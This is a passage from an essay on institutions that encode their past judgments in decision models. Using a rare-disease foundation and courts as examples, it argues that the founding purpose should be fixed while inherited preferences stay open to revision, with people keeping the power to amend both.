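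From this point of view, some of the remedies look like threats. Discounting old judgments would weaken a court's precedents just because they are old. Giving seats to outsiders could let people who never shared a charity's purpose redirect its money. An institution's current members may be the most faithful to its purpose because they chose to work for it.

This objection is right about purposes, but most of what a model learns from incumbents is not a purpose. Suppose the foundation's deed commits it to research on rare diseases but doesn't mention established teams. The preference for established teams came from 28 officers, and no founder, board or court ever adopted it. The foundation can protect the deed from casual change and still question the preference every year. If nobody can trace a pattern in the model's recommendations to a decision by someone with the authority to make it,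 there is little reason to protect the pattern from change.

The foundation could therefore write down its purpose as a fixed condition that every recommendation must meet, and leave the rest of the model open to revision. To encourage exploration, the model would give a bonus to unusual proposals, but only if they concern rare diseases. Patients and rejected researchers would have a say in how the foundation pursues its purpose, but not in what that purpose is. The model would expire after three years, but the deed would stay in force.

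A court needs a different arrangement because its past decisions have authority of their own. A model that helps a court find and apply precedents should give full weight to an old ruling that still stands, and none to a recent one that a higher court has overturned. Many courts also preserve disagreement without weakening the decision. Judges who lose a vote publish their reasons in a dissent that a later court can adopt, while the majority's ruling still binds everyone. The foundation could do the same by storing the arguments of the 12 alongside each decision.

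The line between a purpose and a way of pursuing it is not always clear. If a founder wrote that grants should go to "proven investigators," the 28 could reasonably say that their preference is part of the deed, while the 12 could reply that a newcomer can prove herself with a good pilot study. The board or a court should settle that argument and give reasons that later members can read and challenge. The model should not settle it by averaging past ratings.

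A purpose can also become impossible to pursue or turn out to be wrong. Doctors might eradicate the disease, or the deed might exclude a group of patients for reasons that nobody would now defend. The institution then needs a way to change its purpose. The procedure may reasonably be slow and demanding, such as a vote by a large majority of the board followed by a court's approval. An institution that builds its purpose into a model should make sure that this procedure can change the model too.
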